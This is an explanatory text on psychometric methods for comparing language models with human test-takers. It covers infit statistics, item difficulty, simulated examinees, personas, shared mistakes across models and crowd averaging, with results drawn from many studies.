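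Suppose ten strong students each have a 73% chance of getting an item right, and ten weak students each have a 27% chance. The model expects about ten right answers in total, but they can come from different students:

| Strong students who are right | Weak students who are right | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.07 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.54 |

Ability fully determines who gets the item right in the top row and has no effect in the bottom row. In every row, half the students get it right, so the item's success rate alone would not show how much ability matters.

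A related statistic, the *outfit*, divides each squared difference by its own expected value and then averages the results. A single unexpected answer can dominate this average. If a student with a 99% chance of answering an item correctly gets it wrong, that answer counts as 99 in the average, compared with about 1 for a typical answer. Researchers often prefer the infit for this reason.

### Whether the same items are hard for both

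In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made more errors on tasks that people found harder, but made some errors at every level of difficulty. Those models are long out of date, but the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that newer models still occasionally fail easy questions.

A general trend of this kind is weak evidence about individual items. Säuberli and colleagues studied 549 items from NAEP, a national assessment of American schoolchildren, and 504 from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English. For each of 18 open models, they correlated the share of students who got an item right with the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

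Students' results and the models' probabilities agreed most closely in reading. On the easiest of the four levels of Cambridge exams, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models, so students' results accounted for 10% to 31% of the variance in the models' probabilities. On the NAEP items, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and the correlations varied a lot from grade to grade. For some fourth-grade history items, the correlation was negative, meaning the models were more confident on the items that children found harder.

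Noise in the human data can't explain why language models and students agree so weakly on which items are hard. Säuberli and colleagues used NAEP's own item response models to predict how an average student would do on each item, and the correlation between these predictions and students' actual results was close to 1. Larger language models didn't agree with students more closely than smaller ones did.

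The figures are also a best case, because the researchers tuned each model's temperature to match the students' answers as closely as possible on the same items they used for the evaluation. They raised the temperature because most of the models were overconfident, putting almost all their probability on one option. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, and different items might be hard for a model that writes out its reasoning.

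The students' percentages also reflect differences between people, while a model's uncertainty comes from a single respondent. Even a perfect correlation between the two would show only that a model's uncertainty is higher on items where students' answers differ more.

The gap can be much wider on a test with pictures and formulas. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on 22 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The chatbots were an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and each took the test 20 times. These are some of the success rates:

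| Question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 8 | 97% | 99% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Averaged over the 22 questions, the students got 71% right and the chatbots 76%. But the correlation between the two groups' success rates on individual questions is about −0.07. With so few questions, the true value could be between roughly −0.5 and 0.4, which rules out close agreement on a test like this one.

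The chatbots' percentages combine differences between the six chatbots with run-to-run variability.

Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked for differential item functioning, the method from the cricket example. They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 questions in the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which is closer to the SAT or GRE. The statistical tests treated the chatbots' repeated runs as separate respondents, but runs of one chatbot resemble each other more than 20 students do, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

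In other cases, the agreement is strong. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, describe an earlier study of algebra items in which the difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from people's answers. This is probably because harder algebra items mostly need more steps, and each extra step gives both students and models another chance to make a mistake. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also cite work in which the number of steps and the likely misconceptions in a model's solution helped predict how hard people would find new mathematics items.

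Results on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems were in between. A model's accuracy closely followed people's across broad categories, but much less closely when only one noun changed.

Even a correlation of 0.83 can go with large errors. In the algebra study, the item difficulties obtained from GPT-3.5 were in nearly the right order but were typically off by 1.9, on a test whose items ranged only from −2 to 2. An error of that size would turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into a predicted chance of 87%.

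### Answers that fit too well

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used the infit to compare a model's answers with people's. They started with data from 6,245 Korean adults, who had rated on a four-point scale how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or phone, such as sending a file. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model to these ratings and kept its difficulties fixed.

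Next, they gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b descriptions of 1,300 invented people with the same mix of ages, education, regions and sexes, and asked it to answer each item as the person described would. The results may not carry over to reasoning tests, because the questionnaire was about people's own skills and the model was playing a role.

Infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 for the real people, but was between 0.45 and 0.68 for the model on 12 of the 14 items. The model's values are also well below 0.88, the average infit expected on tests this short if answers followed the human scale exactly. Once the model had a description, chance had little effect on its answers.

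Repeated runs support this reading. Song and Hong had the model answer three times for each of 200 invented people. The variance between its answers for the same person was about a third of what the human scale implied. The temperature was 1, so a low temperature wasn't the cause.

The other two items, which asked about scanning a computer and a phone for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78. Most of this misfit arose because the model consistently treated malware scanning as much harder than people did. When the researchers estimated the difficulties from the model's own answers, while keeping other features of the human scale, the infits fell to 0.73 and 1.08. A high infit can therefore come from a consistent disagreement about difficulty as well as from random answers.

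The low infits also depended on using the human scale. When Song and Hong fitted a new scale to the language model's answers alone, the difficulties spread out and the infits were no longer low. A Rasch model has no fixed unit, so it can describe very predictable answers by placing respondents and items further apart. A researcher who had only the language model's answers could easily have missed how little they varied.

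Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the respondents, also did not reveal the model's lower variance. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for people and about 0.94 for the model. Alpha depends on the ratio between two kinds of variance, and both were smaller for the model by about the same proportion.

The model almost never chose the lowest rating, giving it for 0.2% of the computer questions, compared with 21.5% for people. Among people over 60 with no more than a primary education, 86% gave the lowest rating to every computer task, but none of the invented people in that group did. Adding facts about a person's devices and internet use helped only a little.

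### Simulated examinees

Test makers would like to try out new questions on language models instead of students, because trials with students are slow and expensive. For this to work, the simulated students have to differ from one another about as much as real students do.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 fraction-subtraction problems and the answers of 536 middle-school students. They had each of eight model configurations take the whole test 536 times at a temperature of 1. In the simplest condition, they asked the models for a typical student's answers. They then estimated abilities on a scale where the real students had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

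In seven of the eight configurations, the standard deviation of the ability estimates was below 0.45, and for one version of Gemini 3.0 Flash it was 0.03. In a Rasch model the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so nearly all 536 runs of that version must have had the same number right. Several configurations also scored much too high, with average abilities of up to 1.40.

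Some of this narrowness comes from asking the model to predict a typical student's answers, since perfect predictions would be identical in all 536 runs. The runs also came from a single respondent, so there was little reason to expect them to vary as much as 536 students.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.96, almost the same as the students'. But its 536 runs contained only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students. In 64% of the runs, every answer was right.

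Zhou and colleagues then described a different student to the model in each run. They divided the test into five skills, such as simplifying fractions or borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones the student had mastered. For example, a student who can't borrow might answer 4⅓ − 2⅔ with 2⅓, by subtracting the smaller fraction from the larger. Five skills give 32 possible profiles. In one condition, they drew the profiles at random, and in another they drew them in the proportions estimated from the real students' answers.

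The table shows four of the eight configurations. The rank correlation measures whether the simulated answers put the 15 problems in the same order of difficulty as the students' answers.

| Configuration | Measure | No profile | Random profiles | Profiles in the students' proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard deviation | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
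| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Profiles helped the Gemini models a great deal, but weaker models simulated the stronger students poorly. Given the profile of a student who had mastered all five skills, Qwen 3.5 27B still scored only about as well as an average student.

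The researchers created the added spread by deciding how much the simulated students should differ. The experiment shows that a good model can turn a description of partial knowledge into plausible mistakes, which is useful for trying out questions, but it doesn't show that a model's own answers vary the way people's do.

The results in the last column look somewhat better than they should, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the proportions from the same 536 students they then tried to reproduce. The random profiles are a fairer test, since they used no information about how common each profile was, and they still produced most of the improvement. The study used only one short test on one narrow topic.

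In the research that Zhou and colleagues review, other ways of steering models had mixed results. Giving a model an ability score to imitate had almost no effect without extra training. Describing the four official NAEP achievement levels worked better, and the simulated answers reproduced the difficulty order of mathematics items with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

### Whether one scale can measure both

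Placing a language model on a human scale assumes that the scale measures the same thing in models as in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) disputes this. Test makers estimate item difficulties from a human population, such as English-speaking adults, so the difficulties may not hold for a model, which isn't part of that population. The ability being measured may also be specific to humans, and a test designed around how people differ may miss how models differ. A model will still get a score, but the paper argues that nobody should treat it as a measure of the human ability without checking the test again on models.

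Suppose a test has ten easy items with a difficulty of −2 and ten hard items with a difficulty of 2. A student gets nine easy items and one hard item right, while a language model gets five of each right. Both have ten right answers, so the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0, which implies an 88% chance of success on each easy item and a 12% chance on each hard item. These probabilities describe the student well and the language model very badly. The infit, calculated over each respondent's answers, is 0.86 for the student and 3.8 for the language model.

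Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) are more optimistic about human scales. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, they gave several language models eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international school test, and used item response models to compare the language models' proficiency with that of 56 human populations. The results differed from those of the usual method, which compares percentages of correct answers.

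Many AI tests report "human performance" from whoever was available. The figure for MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, came from six university students. PATCH avoids this problem by using TIMSS, which has items that experts wrote and tried out, and representative samples of students. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) has a similar aim, and ties 18 scales of AI capability to human success rates.

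A design like this can show which students would be expected to do as well as the model on the same items. That is useful, especially to a school deciding how much a chatbot could help someone cheat. The design can't show that the same items are hard for the model, or that the model would match those students on a different mathematics test. To show either, the items' difficulty for students would have to predict the model's results item by item.

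Another approach, *factor analysis*, uses correlations between answers to find underlying dimensions. If people who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, but not always in reading, it will find one dimension for mathematics and another for reading. Researchers can run the same analysis on many language models and compare the dimensions with those found in people.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires didn't measure similar traits in people and in the models, and that the models might not have those traits.

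*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) applied the idea to 37 models and several questionnaires about work. It found that models blurred distinctions that people make. On average, 67% of pairs of subscales were too closely related in the models' answers to count as separate, compared with 33% in people's answers.

They also showed that similarities between models and people can easily mislead. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the match between the models' dimensions and the human ones averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But shuffled data averaged 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. The model whose answers to individual items were most like people's failed to reproduce the human dimensions on one questionnaire.

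These findings contradict PATCH less than they seem to. Attitude questions have no right answer, so a model can only imitate how people's opinions correlate. But a person and a model that both reach the right answer to a fraction problem by sound reasoning have taken some of the same steps. Evidence that models lack a human-like structure of attitudes is therefore weak evidence about how they do mathematics.

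*CogBattery* (2026) is closer to reasoning tests, because it gave models cognitive tasks that people had also done. Across 54 models, a single dimension accounted for 39% of the variance, and a model's position on it correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of its parameter count. In a comparison with 345 people on five tasks, the expected groups of related tasks stood out more clearly in people than in models, but the difference (0.18, interval −0.10 to 0.37) could be due to chance.

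A dimension that follows size so closely is hard to interpret. Large language models may do better at both law and chemistry because they are large, even if the two subjects share no skills. *Quantifying construct validity* (2026) addresses this with a statistical model that separates size from capabilities. In that model, size affects capabilities, and only capabilities affect test results.

Some dimensions do not reflect ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) grouped MMLU items by how models answered them, and the groups depended on which letter was the correct answer. This could happen if some models prefer a particular letter, as Phi-3-mini did with A. Those models would do well on all the items where that letter is correct, whatever the subject, and this would look like a shared skill in a factor analysis.

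Factor analysis describes how respondents differ from one another, so even for people it can't show how any one of them solves a problem. Two groups could have the same dimensions while using different methods, or different dimensions because one group's members are more alike.

Predicting success on single items tests more directly whether a human difficulty scale works for a language model. On the chemistry test, the chatbots' average was 5 points above the students'. If the questions' difficulty for students also held for the chatbots, they should have got question 22 right roughly 70% of the time and question 19, which 37% of students got right, a little over 40% of the time. Their actual success rates were 24% on question 22 and 80% on question 19.

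## Many people compared with many runs: range of answers and shared mistakes

Success rates treat all wrong answers alike, so they can't show how widely answers range over the options. Take the earlier question about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and suppose that 100 people and 100 runs of one model answer it like this:

| Option | People | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4% lower (correct) | 50 | 97 |
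| B: unchanged | 30 | 3 |
| C: 4% higher | 15 | 0 |
| D: 40% higher | 5 | 0 |

Two people picked at random would give the same answer about 37% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365), compared with 94% for two runs.

The variation in the two columns also has different causes, as with Tang and colleagues' five students and five runs. The 30 people who chose "unchanged" probably believe that equal percentages cancel out, so most of them would choose it again next week and would get a similar question about a pay cut wrong. Nothing distinguishes the three runs that chose B from the other 97, and if all 100 started again, a different few would choose it.

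Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether runs of a language model differ from one another the way people do. If each run had its own gaps in knowledge, some runs would tend to get questions that need the same knowledge right, and others would tend to get them wrong. Ali detected no such pattern across independent runs of one model. A pattern appeared only when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or a set of solved examples.

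Most of the variation in people's answers seems to be stable over time. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61% of the variance in how far answers were from each question's average was stable, while 39% changed between the two occasions. These were survey questions, so the split could differ on a test.

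Raising the temperature doesn't make a model's runs vary in the way that different people's answers do. If the model in the example answers with a single letter, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change its split from 97 and 3 to about 85 and 15, but C and D would still get almost nothing. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from sentences containing "only" or "even". For the "only" sentences, people's ratings averaged 4.31 out of 5, and the model gave a 5 in all 2,400 runs. On a subset of the sentences, the model's ratings stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2.

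### How much of the human range models show

In *CogGym*, a much larger comparison from September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models, with ten runs per question. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2, answering without extended reasoning, showed 72% of the variability of human answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%.

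CogGym's tasks only partly resemble a standardised test. Like exam items, they pair a short text, picture or video with a fixed set of options or a rating scale. But they involve common-sense judgements, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, and many have no right answer. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

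In one task, people see some numbers from an unknown computer program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely. The three leading models answered that it was in every run, because all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have hedged between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". Wu and colleagues picked this example because the gap was so large, but it also illustrates why the percentages don't apply to the GRE. In an exam, "odd numbers" might well be the intended rule, and a model that gives the right answer every time has no variability to measure.

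Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, have good evidence that the wider human range is not just carelessness, even though many of these participants are strangers working online for a small fee. They asked 25 to 30 people per item to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as contaminated water from a drought. When a new group rated 30 of the 210 items, the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first group's, and the spread was about the same. Eight reasoning models, with 30 runs each, almost never varied as much as people. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on every item.

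*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 267 first-year students on a 21-item multiple-choice physics test about relative motion. Each model answered every item 30 times. The test wasn't available online, so the models can't have memorised it. Students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

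When the models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option every time, while students' wrong answers were more spread out. On one item that about 84% of students got right, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs. On another, it chose one wrong option in 93% of its runs, but a high reasoning setting raised its accuracy on that item from 7% to 90%. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings rather than from mistakes in physics, so their wrong answers might be less concentrated on a test without pictures.

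### Personas and predicted distributions

Researchers who want a model to stand in for a group of people have tried to widen its range of answers. A common method is to give each run a *persona*, a description of the person it should answer as. The skill profiles for simulated fraction students were personas, and they worked well with the strongest models.

Results on surveys are mixed. Ahn and colleagues analysed four datasets in which models answered as specific real people. For a typical question, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 49%, 58%, 63% and 99% of the human standard deviation. The 99% came from a political survey.

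A model can closely match the spread of human answers and still fail to predict how individuals will answer. When researchers trained a model further on people's earlier answers, its spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it became worse at predicting how particular people would deviate from the average on particular questions.

Running a model repeatedly with the same persona adds little variance. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the variance of GPT-5-mini's answers across such runs was 12% of the variance among real people that the persona left unexplained, ranging from 4.5% for a question on life satisfaction to 31.5% for one on loyalty to leaders. In the survey that Ahn and colleagues used, people's own inconsistency accounted for 39% of the variance. The surveys are different, but a model with a fixed persona may vary less than one person who answers twice.

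Personas work better on tasks that ask for ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 99 people produced ideas in 28 categories and 99 ordinary model sessions produced ideas in 23. Personas brought the models' diversity up to about the human level, and descriptions of ordinary people worked better than descriptions of creative ones. Personas probably help more on these tasks because many different ideas are acceptable, whereas a problem such as finding the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 111 has only one correct answer.

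Another method is to ask the model for the whole distribution at once. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the model answers a question about trust in vaccines with four probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, instead of choosing one option.

A model matches the distribution of people's answers much better when it states a distribution than when it is run repeatedly. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and people's on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. On text experiments, the median distance was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 with ten separate runs. Random answers scored 0.28, about the same as the separate runs, and two halves of the human sample differed by about 0.05.

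But a stated distribution is a prediction about other people. A good mathematics teacher can predict that 30% of a class will choose "unchanged" without being tempted by that answer. Similarly, a model could accurately predict the human column of the table and still choose A in 97 of its own 100 runs.

### Mistakes that people share

Tang and colleagues describe students' mistakes as individual, with each student's mistakes clustering in areas they have practiced little. Different students must still make the same mistakes fairly often, because wrong answer options based on known mistakes would hardly work otherwise.

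The earlier experiments include cases where many participants made the same mistake. In the syllogism about architects and chemists, 69% of participants were wrong, and 47% gave the same wrong conclusion, although they had eight wrong options to choose from. Nearly everyone who read about the stew and the stove made the same error.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected students' answers to 3,202 four-option questions in subjects including mathematics, physics and reading comprehension, and tested open models on the same questions. When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the most popular wrong answer among students 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong answer at random. Models with 0.5 billion parameters chose it nearly as often as models with 72 billion.

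The results also allow a rough estimate of how often students choose the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues score a model's wrong answer by dividing the share of students who chose that distractor by the share who chose the most popular one. In one setting, the smallest model spread its wrong answers almost evenly over the three distractors (39%, 32% and 29%), and its average score was 0.65. This implies that the two less popular distractors together attracted about 85% as many students as the most popular one, which therefore took about 54% of the wrong answers. Two students who both missed an item would then choose the same distractor at least 40% of the time (0.54² + 0.23² + 0.23² = 0.40).

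That is somewhat above the 33% expected from random wrong answers. Some of the difference may be noise, because as few as 50 students answered some questions.

Tang and colleagues may still be right that each student makes a different combination of mistakes. One student might believe that percentages cancel but understand averages, while another might understand percentages but not averages. Each mistake can be common in the class even if no two students make the same set.

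### Human fallacies in models

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues tested this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026), using the *erotetic theory of reasoning*, which predicts when people will draw a wrong conclusion. According to the theory, people treat a statement with several possibilities as a question, and drop the possibilities that don't seem to match the next piece of information.

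In one example, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while the second possibility is the true one. But the king matches the first possibility, and in an earlier experiment 60% of people said that Mary must have an ace.

Richardson and colleagues had a program generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and worded them as stories about subjects such as alchemy, so that models couldn't rely on familiar facts. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. For each model, they calculated the share of its wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy:

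fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

The fallacy rate tended to be higher in more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). Capability here means a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. The share of correct answers averaged 41% and did not correlate with capability.

This evidence is suggestive, but a correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. The fallacy rate can rise only if models commit more fallacies or make fewer errors overall, and neither trend was significant by itself. The models date from early 2025 or before. Nobody gave the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" means the answers match a theory of human reasoning.

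People often reach different conclusions when the same premises come in a different order. Order also affected most of the models, which committed significantly fewer fallacies when the premises were reversed. Reversing them turned 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers, though some of those answers might also have changed if the model had been rerun with the premises in their original order.

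An earlier study by two members of the same group, *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), found a similar trend in OpenAI's models. GPT-3 showed human-like fallacies on 18% of the 61 problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%.

Studdiford and Lupyan used their everyday problems to compare models with people. In 15 of the 22 combinations of category and question format, the small model Gemma-4-12B matched individual people's answers as closely as those people matched their own answers when asked again. Yet the strongest models avoided many of the human errors. Both results can be true because a model can make fewer mistakes while a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones people also make.

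### The same wrong answer from different models

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using many models may not solve the problem of repeated runs being too alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
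|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (four options) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard (mostly ten options) | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both erred. A regression on the HELM data implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would do so about 74% of the time. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points.

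Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong for the same answer. Accurate models make few real errors, so faulty questions are a larger share of the ones they miss.

Counting only joint errors ignores how often two models fail on the same questions in the first place. But simply counting how often they agree is misleading too, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, on unrelated sets of questions, will both be right on 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a statistic called CAPA:

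κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, so the chance agreement is 65.3%. If they are both right on 72 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 9, their observed agreement is 81%, and κ is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45. If they chose the same wrong answer on only 4, κ would be 0.31.

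The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models with nearly even probabilities don't count as opposites just because their top choices differ. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Even so, a positive κ doesn't prove that models are unusually alike. Any two respondents who find the same questions hard will have a κ above zero, and that would include most pairs of students.

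Newer models still share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. The researchers compared the number of shared wrong answers with the number expected from each model's preferences for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 shared significantly more wrong answers than expected with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Opus 4.7 the excess wasn't significant, but there were only 12 questions that both models got wrong.

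In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with the 60% Kim and colleagues found on HELM. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a figure for a whole group of models depends on how many of them failed. If only one model misses a question, for example, that counts as full agreement. Some of the questions were also unfair. One option read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models got that item right.

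Direct comparisons with people are rare. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models and two people label students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. A chance-corrected agreement score similar to CAPA was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models and about 0.59 between the people. The models agreed less with the final human labels (0.52 to 0.60) than with one another, which suggests they shared errors. But diagnosing a student's mistake is a matter of judgement, unlike solving an equation.

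The exam-question results fit the same pattern, at about 40% for two students and 60% for two models on HELM. The questions and subjects differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What averaging cancels

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that a crowd's average can be more accurate than most of its members because their errors are partly independent, so averaging cancels the errors and keeps what the members have in common. The answers must vary widely, and their errors must be only weakly correlated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), even seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's opinions less diverse and its average less accurate.

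If n respondents have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ:

variance of the average error = variance of one error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. If a typical forecast is off by 10 points, the average of 100 forecasts would typically be off by 4.6 points with a correlation of 0.2, and by 9.0 points with a correlation of 0.8.

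Repeated runs of one model are even less useful if the model has a consistent bias. If the true value is 50 and a model's estimates vary around 60, more runs will bring the average closer to 60.

On multiple-choice tests, answers are combined by majority vote instead of averaged. The 15 models in the Colombian law test had an average accuracy of 75%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 84% of the time, below the 91% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions. The vote was still more accurate than the average model, so some errors did cancel, and someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* therefore goes too far in concluding that voting doesn't help.

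A vote can also fail to correct mistakes that many people share. The 100 people would choose the right answer to the price question by 50 votes to 30, but on the syllogism about architects they would choose the wrong one by 47% to 31%, and a larger group would make that result more certain.
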